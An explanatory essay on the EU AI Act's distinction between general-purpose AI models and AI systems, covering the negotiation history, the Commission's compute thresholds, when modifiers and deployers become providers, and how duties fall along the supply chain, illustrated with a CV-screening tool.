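# The EU AI Act's split between general-purpose AI models and AI systems

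## How the Act came to have two sets of rules

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. It sets one group of duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models and another for companies that supply or use AI systems. GPT-4, for example, is a model, produced by training on large amounts of data, and has no user interface of its own. ChatGPT is a system, which OpenAI made by adding a chat window and other software to models of this kind. According to *Recital 97* of the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), models are essential components of AI systems but need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems themselves. A company that builds its own model into its own product, as OpenAI does, has to meet both sets of duties.

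### Definitions and risk levels

Article 3 defines the Act's terms. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the article as it has stood since the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. An **AI system** is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs (predictions, content, recommendations, decisions) that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. A **general-purpose AI model**, or GPAI model, is an AI model that displays significant generality, competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of downstream systems, meaning products that developers build on it. Models used only for research, development or prototyping before release do not count.

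A **GPAI system**, such as ChatGPT, is an AI system that is based on a GPAI model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. A tool that only sorts job applications has a single purpose, so it is an ordinary AI system even if it uses a GPAI model such as GPT-4 to do the sorting.

A **provider** develops an AI system or a GPAI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. A **deployer** uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The definition of deployer mentions only systems. So a firm that rents access to a model and sells a product built on it is the provider of a system, and its business customers are the deployers.

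The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and, from December 2026, systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. High-risk systems, the next level, may go on sale but must meet strict requirements. They include software that ranks CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, as well as safety components in transport networks and surgical robots. Limited-risk systems mainly have transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. The fourth level covers all other systems, which pose minimal or no risk.

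The Act classifies GPAI models separately from AI systems. Basic duties apply to all GPAI models, and additional duties apply to those with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. A system's risk level depends mostly on what it is for, whereas a model's class depends on how capable it is. Classification by capability was not in the original draft, and adding it took two and a half years of negotiation.

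### One set of rules, 2021 to 2022

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft covered only AI systems. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the rules varied with a system's characteristics and risk, and that they included a conformity assessment (a check that a system meets the requirements), which the Commission adapted from EU product safety law.

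Product safety law depends on what a product is for. The Act calls this the "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An exam-scoring system is high-risk because its provider offers it for scoring exams. But a provider that offers its system for almost any use has specified no purpose that anyone could check against the list of high-risk uses. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, attribute this gap to the proposal's date, April 2021, when the general public hardly knew such technology.

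Member state governments negotiate in the Council of the EU under a presidency that rotates every six months, and their approach to general-purpose AI changed between presidencies. The Slovenian presidency's draft left general-purpose AI as such outside the Act, with duties arising only when someone sold or used it for an application the Act covered. The French presidency reversed this in 2022 by attaching duties to general-purpose AI that might be used as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech presidency finished the text, which ministers adopted unanimously on 6 December 2022.

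That text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), defined a "general purpose AI system" as one that its provider intends for generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition, question answering or translation. Articles 4a to 4c contained the rules:

- Under Article 4a, the duties applied even if the provider supplied the system as a pre-trained model and left the fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) to the user.
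- Article 4b extended the requirements for high-risk systems to any general purpose AI system that could serve as a high-risk system or as a component of one. They would take effect only through a later implementing act, within 18 months of the law's entry into force, in which the Commission would adapt them to the technology. Providers also had to give companies further down the chain the information they needed to comply.
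- Article 4c exempted a provider that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it failed if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse.

Article 4a shows that the Council did not yet separate models from systems. It treated a pre-trained model on its own as one form in which a general purpose AI system might reach the market. Because these systems lacked a specific purpose, Article 4b defined their "intended purpose" as possible high-risk use. Kohn and van Neerven describe the Czech version as imposing all the high-risk obligations, which makes it sound harsher than the adopted text was, because that text left so much to the implementing act.

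Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, objected even to this. Its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022) argued that including general-purpose AI at all undermined the risk-based approach. Bitkom wanted the law to guarantee cooperation along the supply chain, so that the company offering the final product could comply. Three governments made much the same argument a year later.

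### Parliament's "foundation models"

The position the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 instead targeted a new category, the "foundation model". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* describes this as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A new Article 28b placed duties directly on the providers of these models, whatever the risk category of the eventual use. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* reports that providers of generative models also had to build in safeguards against output that breaks EU law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

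The Council and Parliament had chosen to regulate different stages of the supply chain. The Council's rules covered general-purpose systems that could be put to high-risk uses, while Parliament's covered the model before anyone had built it into a system. They also disagreed about who should write the details, since the Council left them to implementing acts and Parliament put its requirements in the law itself.

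### The deadlock of November 2023

Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and had to reconcile the two texts in the trilogues, the closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. In October it proposed three tiers of rules. The first set transparency requirements for all foundation models. The second added requirements for "very capable" models, to be identified by training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, basic calculations) used to train them. The third covered widely used general-purpose systems, with use measured by the number of registered users.

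This summary of the tiers comes from a critical statement, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), which the European AI Forum, an industry network, issued with the German model developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies. The signatories argued that compute has no bearing on a model's risk, does not correlate with its capabilities, and would need constant updating as a criterion. The claim about capabilities is too strong, because larger training runs have on the whole produced more capable models. The worry about updating was fair, and the final law requires the Commission to adapt the threshold as technology changes. The signatories still proposed regulating models, with documentation and internal testing for every foundation model, and outside testing and audits for developers that kept their models closed.

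After the trilogue of 24 October an agreement on tiers seemed close, and on 5 November the presidency presented a draft. At a technical meeting on 10 November, France and Germany asked the presidency to retract the whole approach to foundation models, and Parliament's representatives walked out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, later put the odds that day at "maybe 0% or 10%", according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. France and Germany argued that the rules would hurt domestic developers such as the French start-up Mistral. Kohn and van Neerven attribute the reversal to pressure from national AI companies, including Aleph Alpha.

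### Technology or application: the non-paper and its critics

On 18 November France and Germany, now joined by Italy, circulated a non-paper (an informal statement of position) titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. It starts from the premise that the Act regulates the application of AI "and not the technology as such". The three governments argued that risk lies in the application of AI systems, so the law should distinguish models from general-purpose AI systems, and that regulating the systems fits a risk-based approach. For foundation models, they opposed "un-tested norms" and any division into two tiers, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

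The mandatory part was a model card, a document giving details such as the model's number of parameters, its intended use and limitations, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and suspected violations should become public. There would be no sanctions at first. A sanction system could follow, after an observation period and an impact assessment, only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and failed to correct the breaches.

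The risk a model poses depends partly on how it is used. The same model can write birthday greetings or rank job applicants, and only the ranking puts anyone's livelihood at stake. A developer can't foresee every product that others will build with its model, and a law that burdens the developer for all of those products is somewhat disproportionate.

Parliament nevertheless rejected the proposal. Its negotiators wanted binding rules on foundation models in the text of the law. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading the file, had already said that delegating the question was not the desired scenario. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) argues that developers should have duties because a security gap or discriminatory bias in a model spreads to the many applications that share it. It also argues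 that if developers have no duties, the costs of compliance and liability fall on thousands of small companies and public agencies that adapt the model.

This is the better argument, because the non-paper's premise does not settle who should carry the duties. Even if all harm occurs in applications, the firm that sells the recruitment tool may not know what data went into the model or how its developer tested it, and it usually can't retrain the model if something is wrong. Bareis is less fair to the non-paper's enforcement provisions. He wrote that it offered no external check and no sanctioning mechanism, but it offered a weak version of each. His question of how a rule can be mandatory without sanctions is still a good one, at least for the initial period.

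### The compromise

By then the Council and Parliament could each block the other. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 21 November that Germany, France and Italy opposed statutory rules on foundation models, leaving no qualified majority for such rules in sight in the Council, while Parliament would not accept a law without them.

On 19 November, a day after the non-paper, the Commission offered a compromise text. It dropped the term "foundation model" and distinguished "general-purpose AI models" from "general-purpose AI systems", the terms used in today's Act. The Commission kept the tiers, with model cards for all general-purpose AI models and additional duties for those with systemic risk, initially measured by compute. It also added codes of practice to help providers comply. Kohn and van Neerven judged that the text weakened regulation overall.

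As late as 27 November, the Council presidency said at a technical meeting that it would not go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The next day it sent the member states' ambassadors a draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), that imposed binding duties on all providers of GPAI models. Providers could demonstrate compliance through an approved code of practice, and those that did not follow the code had to show another adequate means. The draft presumed that models above 10^26 FLOP had high-impact capabilities.

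The final trilogue began on 6 December. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on foundation models during the first session, which lasted 22 hours, and then spent most of the remaining time on police use of biometric identification. The foundation model agreement was close to the Commission's compromise. It included codes to complement the rules rather than replace them, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*.

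France, Germany and Italy kept the distinction they had asked for, and codes of practice became a recognised way to comply. The three countries also got some delay on sanctions. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which explains the final deal, providers of GPAI models would face no fines in the first year after their rules began to apply. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the model rules became enforceable when that year ended, on 2 August 2026.

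The three governments lost on the main point, and developers of GPAI models have binding duties, in two tiers. Parliament won these duties and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for the upper tier, which was a tenth of the figure in the Council's mandate but higher than Parliament had first wanted. In return, Parliament accepted that the heavier duties, such as evaluating the model and mitigating its risks, would apply only to GPAI models with systemic risk. Supervision was also split, with national authorities responsible for systems and a new AI Office within the Commission responsible for models.

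The final Act has few rules specifically for GPAI systems, the only thing the non-paper had proposed to regulate. The November draft still required providers of GPAI systems with a direct high-risk use to meet adapted high-risk requirements, an idea from the Council's Article 4b, but the negotiators dropped this requirement. The remaining rules were a duty to pass information to downstream providers of high-risk systems, and a procedure for national authorities to work with the AI Office when they suspect that a GPAI system with a direct high-risk use breaks the rules.

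## Where a model ends and a system begins

Every company that builds on another company's model needs to know whether it is supplying a system, a model or both. The Act's brief test, in Recital 97, is that a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. The recital also lists ways to put a model on the market as a model: software libraries, direct downloads, physical copies and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which a customer's software sends requests to the model.

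An API is itself an interface, though for programs rather than people, and companies that offer one often surround the model with safety filters and standing instructions. Recital 97 does not settle which of these parts belong to the model, and the Act defines a GPAI model as an AI model with certain properties without defining "AI model". The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that the "machine" in a machine-based system includes hardware, such as processors and storage, and software, such as code, operating systems and applications. A model is largely software too, so this list does not separate it from the rest of the system.

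This is partly due to haste. MLex's *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down* reports that policymakers admit they negotiated the Act in a rush.

Because the model duties continue to apply inside a system, the boundary matters most when a second company makes changes. That company may owe model duties if it has changed the model, but should owe system duties at most if it has changed only the parts around the model.

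### The threshold for general-purpose models

The European Commission explained how it interprets the model rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Under the guidelines' indicative test, a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text, including code, or as speech), images from text, or video from text. The compute threshold comes from Recital 98 of the Act, which treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and were trained on a large amount of data. Training a billion-parameter model on a large dataset takes roughly 10^23 FLOP.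 The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It regards image and video models as narrower, but flexible enough to qualify.

The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets both conditions but is not general-purpose, because it performs a single task. A chess or weather model trained with the same amount of compute does not qualify either, because it produces none of the listed outputs. A model below the threshold can, exceptionally, qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

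The consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to Hacker and Holweg in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. The Commission raised it after deciding that its smaller example models, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research, were unrepresentative. The draft also treated models that only write code as too narrow to count as general-purpose. Hacker and Holweg objected that code runs medical devices, trading systems and much else, so a model that can write all of it is general in any useful sense. The final guidelines count code as text and do not list coding models as examples of narrow models.

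For an ordinary model, training compute means the operations that directly update its parameters. The European Commission uses a wider count to decide whether a model has systemic risk, for which the Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. This count includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. It need not count the compute used to train a parent model for distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Estimates may be off by up to 30%.

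### One model over its lifecycle

Developers usually keep working on a model after they release it. They fine-tune it, compress it or merge its parameters with those of another version, which makes it hard to say when it has become a different model. The European Commission therefore interprets "model" broadly. It treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities and including everything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, before and after release.

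A provider that releases an updated version of its model keeps its existing duties rather than taking on a new set. It must keep the model's documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, continue to assess and reduce that risk.

This rule connects the successive versions of one company's model. It does not apply when an independent company makes the changes, and it does not specify which parts of a product make up the model at any one time.

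### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that changes another company's GPAI model is a downstream modifier. Under Recital 97, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act has no rule for when it does, so lawyers had to guess. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told MLex that, on one possible reading, fine-tuning significantly shifts the duties only if it makes the purpose of the resulting application risky for health and fundamental rights.

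The European Commission decided that a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

Take a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. One third of that is 10^24 FLOP.

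- A company that fine-tunes the model with 10^21 FLOP has used one three-thousandth of the original compute. It does not become a model provider.
- A company that uses 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP has used half of the original compute, and it does become one. The two training runs add up to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the modified model is still below the threshold for systemic risk.

If the original developer had done the second fine-tune itself, the result would have been the same model at a later point in its lifecycle. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, it can be unclear whether the customer or the developer modified the model. The Commission decides such cases individually, and control over the model's weights (its main parameters) may be an important factor.

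Many developers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is one third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other GPAI model. In the example, the small fine-tune stays below the fallback threshold and the large one exceeds it. But a fine-tune of 10^23 FLOP would be well within the limit if the modifier knew the original figure, and three times over it if not. A customer that modifies a model can therefore become a provider because the developer did not disclose its training compute.

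A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has limited duties. It must document the modification for the authorities and for companies that build on the modified model. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need only cover the data used in the modification. A modifier from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. If the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the duties for such models, including assessing and mitigating the risks.

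The rule has a gap when two companies together cross the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose one trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the second company used only 22% of the original compute, so it does not become a provider under the indicative test. The consultation draft had a separate rule for combined compute, which Hacker and Holweg welcomed because it stopped companies from avoiding the duties by dividing up the work. The final guidelines have no such rule for modifiers. The Commission could still designate such a model as having systemic risk, but it would first have to find out about the model. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal study, also identifies fine-tuning along the supply chain as a possible loophole.

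### Drawing the line by components

Recital 97 leaves open what a model consists of, and none of these thresholds settles the question. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, looked for an answer in existing definitions. They screened 896 academic papers and included 37, and reviewed over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, counting some twice because both searches found them.

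Most of the official definitions go back to the OECD, which drew on a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's environment. By 2024 it also described a model as a core component of a system and as a function that turns inputs into outputs. It acknowledged that people interpret the word "model" differently, and it deliberately left liability out of its definition of an AI system. The EU then used very similar wording in the AI Act, which assigns duties.

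Companies don't use the terms consistently either. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has called the equivalent document a "system card" since GPT-4. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers safety filtering in the product as well as the model.

Sun and colleagues propose that an AI model consists of its trained parameters and their architecture, meaning the exact specification of how the parameters turn an input into an output. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects them with any other components. The proposal covers only neural networks, the technology behind today's general-purpose models. It sorts the usual parts of a product as follows:

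- **Weights** are trained parameters, so they belong to the model.
- **LoRA adapters** also belong to the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional parameters to attach to them. The adapter has no use without the model it modifies.
- **System prompts** belong to the system. They are standing instructions that the model receives as text along with the user's request, and adding one changes no parameters.
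- **Retrieval databases** hold documents that the software looks up and passes to the model when a user asks a question. They contain data rather than trained parameters, so a database built into the product is part of the system.
- **Filters** block or alter inputs and outputs. A filter made of fixed rules belongs to the system. Many filters, however, are small trained models with parameters of their own.

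Sun and colleagues classify trained filters inconsistently. In their component-by-component analysis, such a filter may be part of the model, but in their discussion of the AI Act, they place output filters in the system. Another of their rules suggests an answer. Under that rule, trained parts form one model when they work together on a single inference and cannot perform inference separately, so a filter that can classify text by itself would be a second model within the same system.

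The distinction can determine who is held responsible. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the model could already write such material. The court focused on what they had added, including changes to the system prompts and the configuration of safety constraints. Sun and colleagues also hold the developers responsible, because the developers had changed the system's behaviour without modifying the model. The case fell under Chinese criminal law, but a European regulator could face the same argument from a company that builds on someone else's model.

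### Compute and its critics

The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. It chose compute because many companies have to work out whether they are providers and need a test that is simple to check. Listing all the tasks that make a model general was not feasible. Compute reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, and developers can estimate it fairly easily.

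The Commission made the threshold for modifications relative because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed figure would have treated large and small models unequally. It expects a modification above the one-third threshold to change the model significantly and to involve enough new data to raise copyright questions. Few modifications are that large today, and the Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, the Commission presents the high threshold as an advantage because it lets most developers build on existing models without the burden of provider duties.

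Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, object to compute thresholds in general. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, as part of a project with support or input from Amazon, Microsoft and others. Technological neutrality is the principle that a law should describe what a technology does without favouring one way of building it. The Act's definition of an AI system follows that principle, but its compute thresholds do not. They expect the thresholds to become outdated, because distillation, fine-tuning and specialised small models can match results that once took far more compute. They want the AI Office to reconsider the thresholds, though they understand why industry asked for something measurable.

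Distillation supports their case, since the Commission doesn't count the parent model's training compute toward the distilled model's total. A distilled model can therefore inherit much of its parent's ability and still fall under 10^23 FLOP. The Commission can still treat such a model as general-purpose, so the threshold is less rigid than the criticism suggests. But a company that believes its model is below the threshold has little reason to come forward.

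The case against the one-third rule is stronger. Compute indicates reasonably well what a model can do after its main training run, but poorly how much a later change alters its behaviour. Hacker and Holweg point to emergent misalignment, in which a little fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour widely and unexpectedly. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that light fine-tuning can remove a model's safety guardrails.

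Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech. If the organisation does not count as a provider, it has no duty to assess the danger, and neither does the original developer, who did not do the fine-tuning. The rules for high-risk systems do not cover a chatbot either. However, the Commission holds organisations that make large changes to a model responsible because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee those changes. This implies that the provider should consider smaller changes when it assesses risk, but only for models with systemic risk, since providers of other GPAI models have no duty to assess systemic risks.

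Hacker and Holweg, responding to the consultation draft, would keep the one-third threshold and add a second test. The modifier would carry out "consequence scanning", a structured review of the harm its change might cause, and would become a provider if the review found a major risk. They consider retrieval databases, system prompts, filters and minor fine-tuning normally insubstantial. In their view, extensive fine-tuning can be substantial, and so can fine-tuning on risky data, such as news reports that lead a model to accuse real people of crimes. A prompt that tells the model to produce hate speech could also make its author a provider.

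This would catch dangerous changes that use little compute, but every company that adjusts a model would have to review the consequences, the burden the Commission wanted to avoid. Some of the exceptions also add little. For example, Hacker and Holweg would treat a company as a model provider if its retrieval system served a nuclear power plant, but they acknowledge that such a system would probably be high-risk anyway.

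Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Sun and colleagues, propose counting a modified model as new if its behaviour differs enough from the original's, whether shown by direct measurement or by substitute metrics. This approach comes closest to the Commission's criterion of a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It is also harder to apply, because someone has to test the model before and after the change and decide how much difference is enough.

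Sun and colleagues criticise both proposals for assessing how much has changed, by looking at the behaviour or at the kind of intervention, without first defining what the model is. A new system prompt can make a chatbot behave very differently while every parameter stays the same. A behavioural test run through the chat window would detect a large change but would not show whether the model or the system had caused it. Hacker and Holweg's approach has a similar problem, since it allows a prompt to count as a modification of the model.

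The compute rule largely avoids this problem, though the Commission does not present it that way. The rule counts operations that update parameters, so system prompts and retrieval databases add nothing to the total. It thus treats the parameters as the model, much as Sun and colleagues do, and its weakness is how it measures changes to them.

Sun and colleagues do not claim to know how large a change must be to create a new model. They also leave some cases open, such as changing a network's activation functions (the fixed formulas applied between its layers) without altering its weights. They recommend that the Commission add their definition to its guidelines, which would not require amending the Act.

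## Who owes what along the supply chain

Chapter V of the Act contains the duties for GPAI models, and Chapter III contains those for high-risk systems. A few provisions connect the two chapters by requiring suppliers to pass information to the companies that build on their products. The Digital Omnibus strengthened these provisions in July 2026 but postponed most of them.

### Providers of models

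Every provider of a GPAI model has four main duties, set out in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page:

- It must document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, keep the document up to date, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- Under Article 53(1)(b), it must inform companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The information must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. An annex lists the minimum contents. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.
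- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightholders' opt-outs from data mining.
- It must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

The first two duties do not apply to a provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage. The copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

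Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. These duties concern dangers that a provider can anticipate without knowing its customers. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, lists disinformation, malware and help with chemical weapons as examples.

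### Providers and deployers of high-risk systems

The provider of a high-risk system has duties tied to a particular use. It must manage the system's risks throughout its life, train and test it on data that meet quality criteria, and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must keep logs automatically and be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The provider must document all this and carry out a conformity assessment before the system goes on sale. Afterwards, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

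Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The provider of a recruitment tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, because biometric systems are the only ones on that list that can require assessment by an outside body, as the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) indicates.

Deployers owe less than providers. According to Teichmann, they must follow the provider's instructions, train staff, arrange human oversight, monitor how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also be open with the people affected and stop using a system that poses a risk. Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.

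The Omnibus lightened a few of these duties. Small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may document their systems on a simplified form. Providers and deployers of any AI system must support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Deployers may now also process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do this.

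Article 53(1)(b) is the main link between the duties for models and the duties for systems. A company selling a recruitment tool must state how accurate the tool is and where it fails, and both depend partly on a model that someone else trained. As Teichmann describes the chain, the model developer's documentation is used to write the tool's documentation, which is then used to write the employer's instructions. The developer owes this information to providers of systems at every risk level, but owes nothing under this provision to deployers, who have to rely on what the system's provider tells them.

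### How other companies become providers

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

- **Rebranding.** It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The companies involved may allocate the duties differently by contract.
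- **Substantial modification.** It changes a high-risk system substantially, and the system remains high-risk.
- **New purpose.** It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a GPAI system, so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose that the provider assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. HR later uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. These changes are likely substantial, which would make the retailer the provider.

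Smaller changes are harder to classify, such as retraining the tool on the past year's applications or lowering the shortlist cut-off in the settings. Much depends on how broadly the seller defined the original assessment, since changes planned for in that assessment do not make the retailer a provider. A seller therefore has some influence over how easily its customers become providers.

When another company takes over as provider, the initial provider is no longer responsible for that specific system but must help its successor. Article 25(2) always required it to give the necessary information, technical access and other assistance. The Omnibus added that this includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation.

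An initial provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr notes that the Act doesn't settle where such a restriction must appear, or whether the provider must back it up with technical safeguards.

Article 25(4) applies more widely. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of a part to agree in writing on the information, access and help that the supplier will give. The Omnibus added AI models to the listed parts, though Schnurr had already read the older word "components" as including them. The Omnibus also made breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that both changes came from Parliament, whose officials provisionally agreed on them in March 2026.

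Article 25(4) has no opt-out like the one in Article 25(2), so Schnurr finds it unclear whether a supplier that has ruled out high-risk use must still help when its system becomes a component of a high-risk one. The Omnibus added fines but did not resolve this.

Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools and components from its written-agreement requirement, but not GPAI models. The developer of an open GPAI model may therefore need a written agreement with every provider that downloads the model for a high-risk system, even if the developer has no general duty to give system providers documentation. The developer would probably struggle to arrange these agreements, since it may never learn who those providers are.

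### One CV-screening tool in four versions

The same product, a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants, can involve quite different sets of duties.

| Version | Model developer | Seller of the tool | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on another company's model through an API | Article 53 duties; written agreement with the seller | All duties of a high-risk provider | Deployer duties |
| Built on a lightly fine-tuned model | The same, for the original model | The same, including checks on the fine-tuning data | Deployer duties |
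| Sold by the model's own developer | Article 53 duties and all duties of a high-risk provider | The same company as the developer | Deployer duties |
| General chatbot that an employer uses for screening | Article 53 duties; as maker of the chatbot, help for the employer unless it has opted out | None involved | All duties of a high-risk provider, plus deployer duties |

In every version, a developer whose model has systemic risk also has the Article 55 duties.

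In the first version, it matters whether the API supplies a model or a complete system. In Schnurr's example, a company builds its recruiting tool on a chat-style system that it accesses through an API. He concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changes the chat system's purpose. The company's duties would be the same if it had rented only the model, but the supplier's would differ, because only a system supplier can use the opt-out in Article 25(2). Since many APIs deliver more than the bare model, suppliers have a reason to describe their product as a system.

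The seller in the second version might fine-tune the model on a client's past hiring decisions. This takes far less than a third of the original training compute, so the seller does not become a model provider. It must still check the hiring data, because past decisions may reflect discrimination that the tool would learn to repeat. Article 10's data rules cover the data sets used to develop a high-risk system, but they do not clearly separate the seller's few thousand CVs from the much larger data set the developer used to train the model. The seller has probably never seen that larger set. If it downloaded an open-source model, it may not have the Article 53(1)(b) documentation either.

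The third version has the most duties for one company but the simplest flow of information, since the developer can consult its own records.

In the fourth version, an employer that planned only to use a chatbot becomes responsible for its conformity assessment. The employer did not build the chatbot and may have no engineers who could test it. If the chatbot's maker has validly ruled out high-risk uses, the employer also can't demand help under Article 25(2). Abandoning the plan or buying a purpose-built tool would usually make more sense. That may be a reasonable result, but it depends on the employer noticing that it has changed the chatbot's purpose.

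### When a general-purpose system is high-risk

A GPAI system can be a high-risk system by itself or a component of one, according to *Recital 85* of the Act's preamble, as reproduced by DATUREX. Article 6 has two routes to high-risk status. The first covers a system that is a product regulated by listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second covers a system whose intended purpose is listed in Annex III.

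A chatbot is high-risk if its provider offers it for ranking job applicants. A chatbot offered as a general assistant is not high-risk merely because it could rank applicants, but it becomes high-risk if an employer gives it that purpose.

Everyday use is less clear. Schnurr imagines a company that gives all its employees a general AI assistant. Its HR staff use the assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills and degrees, but they rank the applicants themselves. If this counts as a new purpose, many employers will become providers of high-risk systems without having decided to. If it never counts, an employer could let a chatbot shape every shortlist and avoid the duties by having a person write the final ranking.

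The Act exempts listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as preparatory tasks, but never exempts systems that profile people. Summarising one CV might qualify, while comparing applicants' suitability probably would not.

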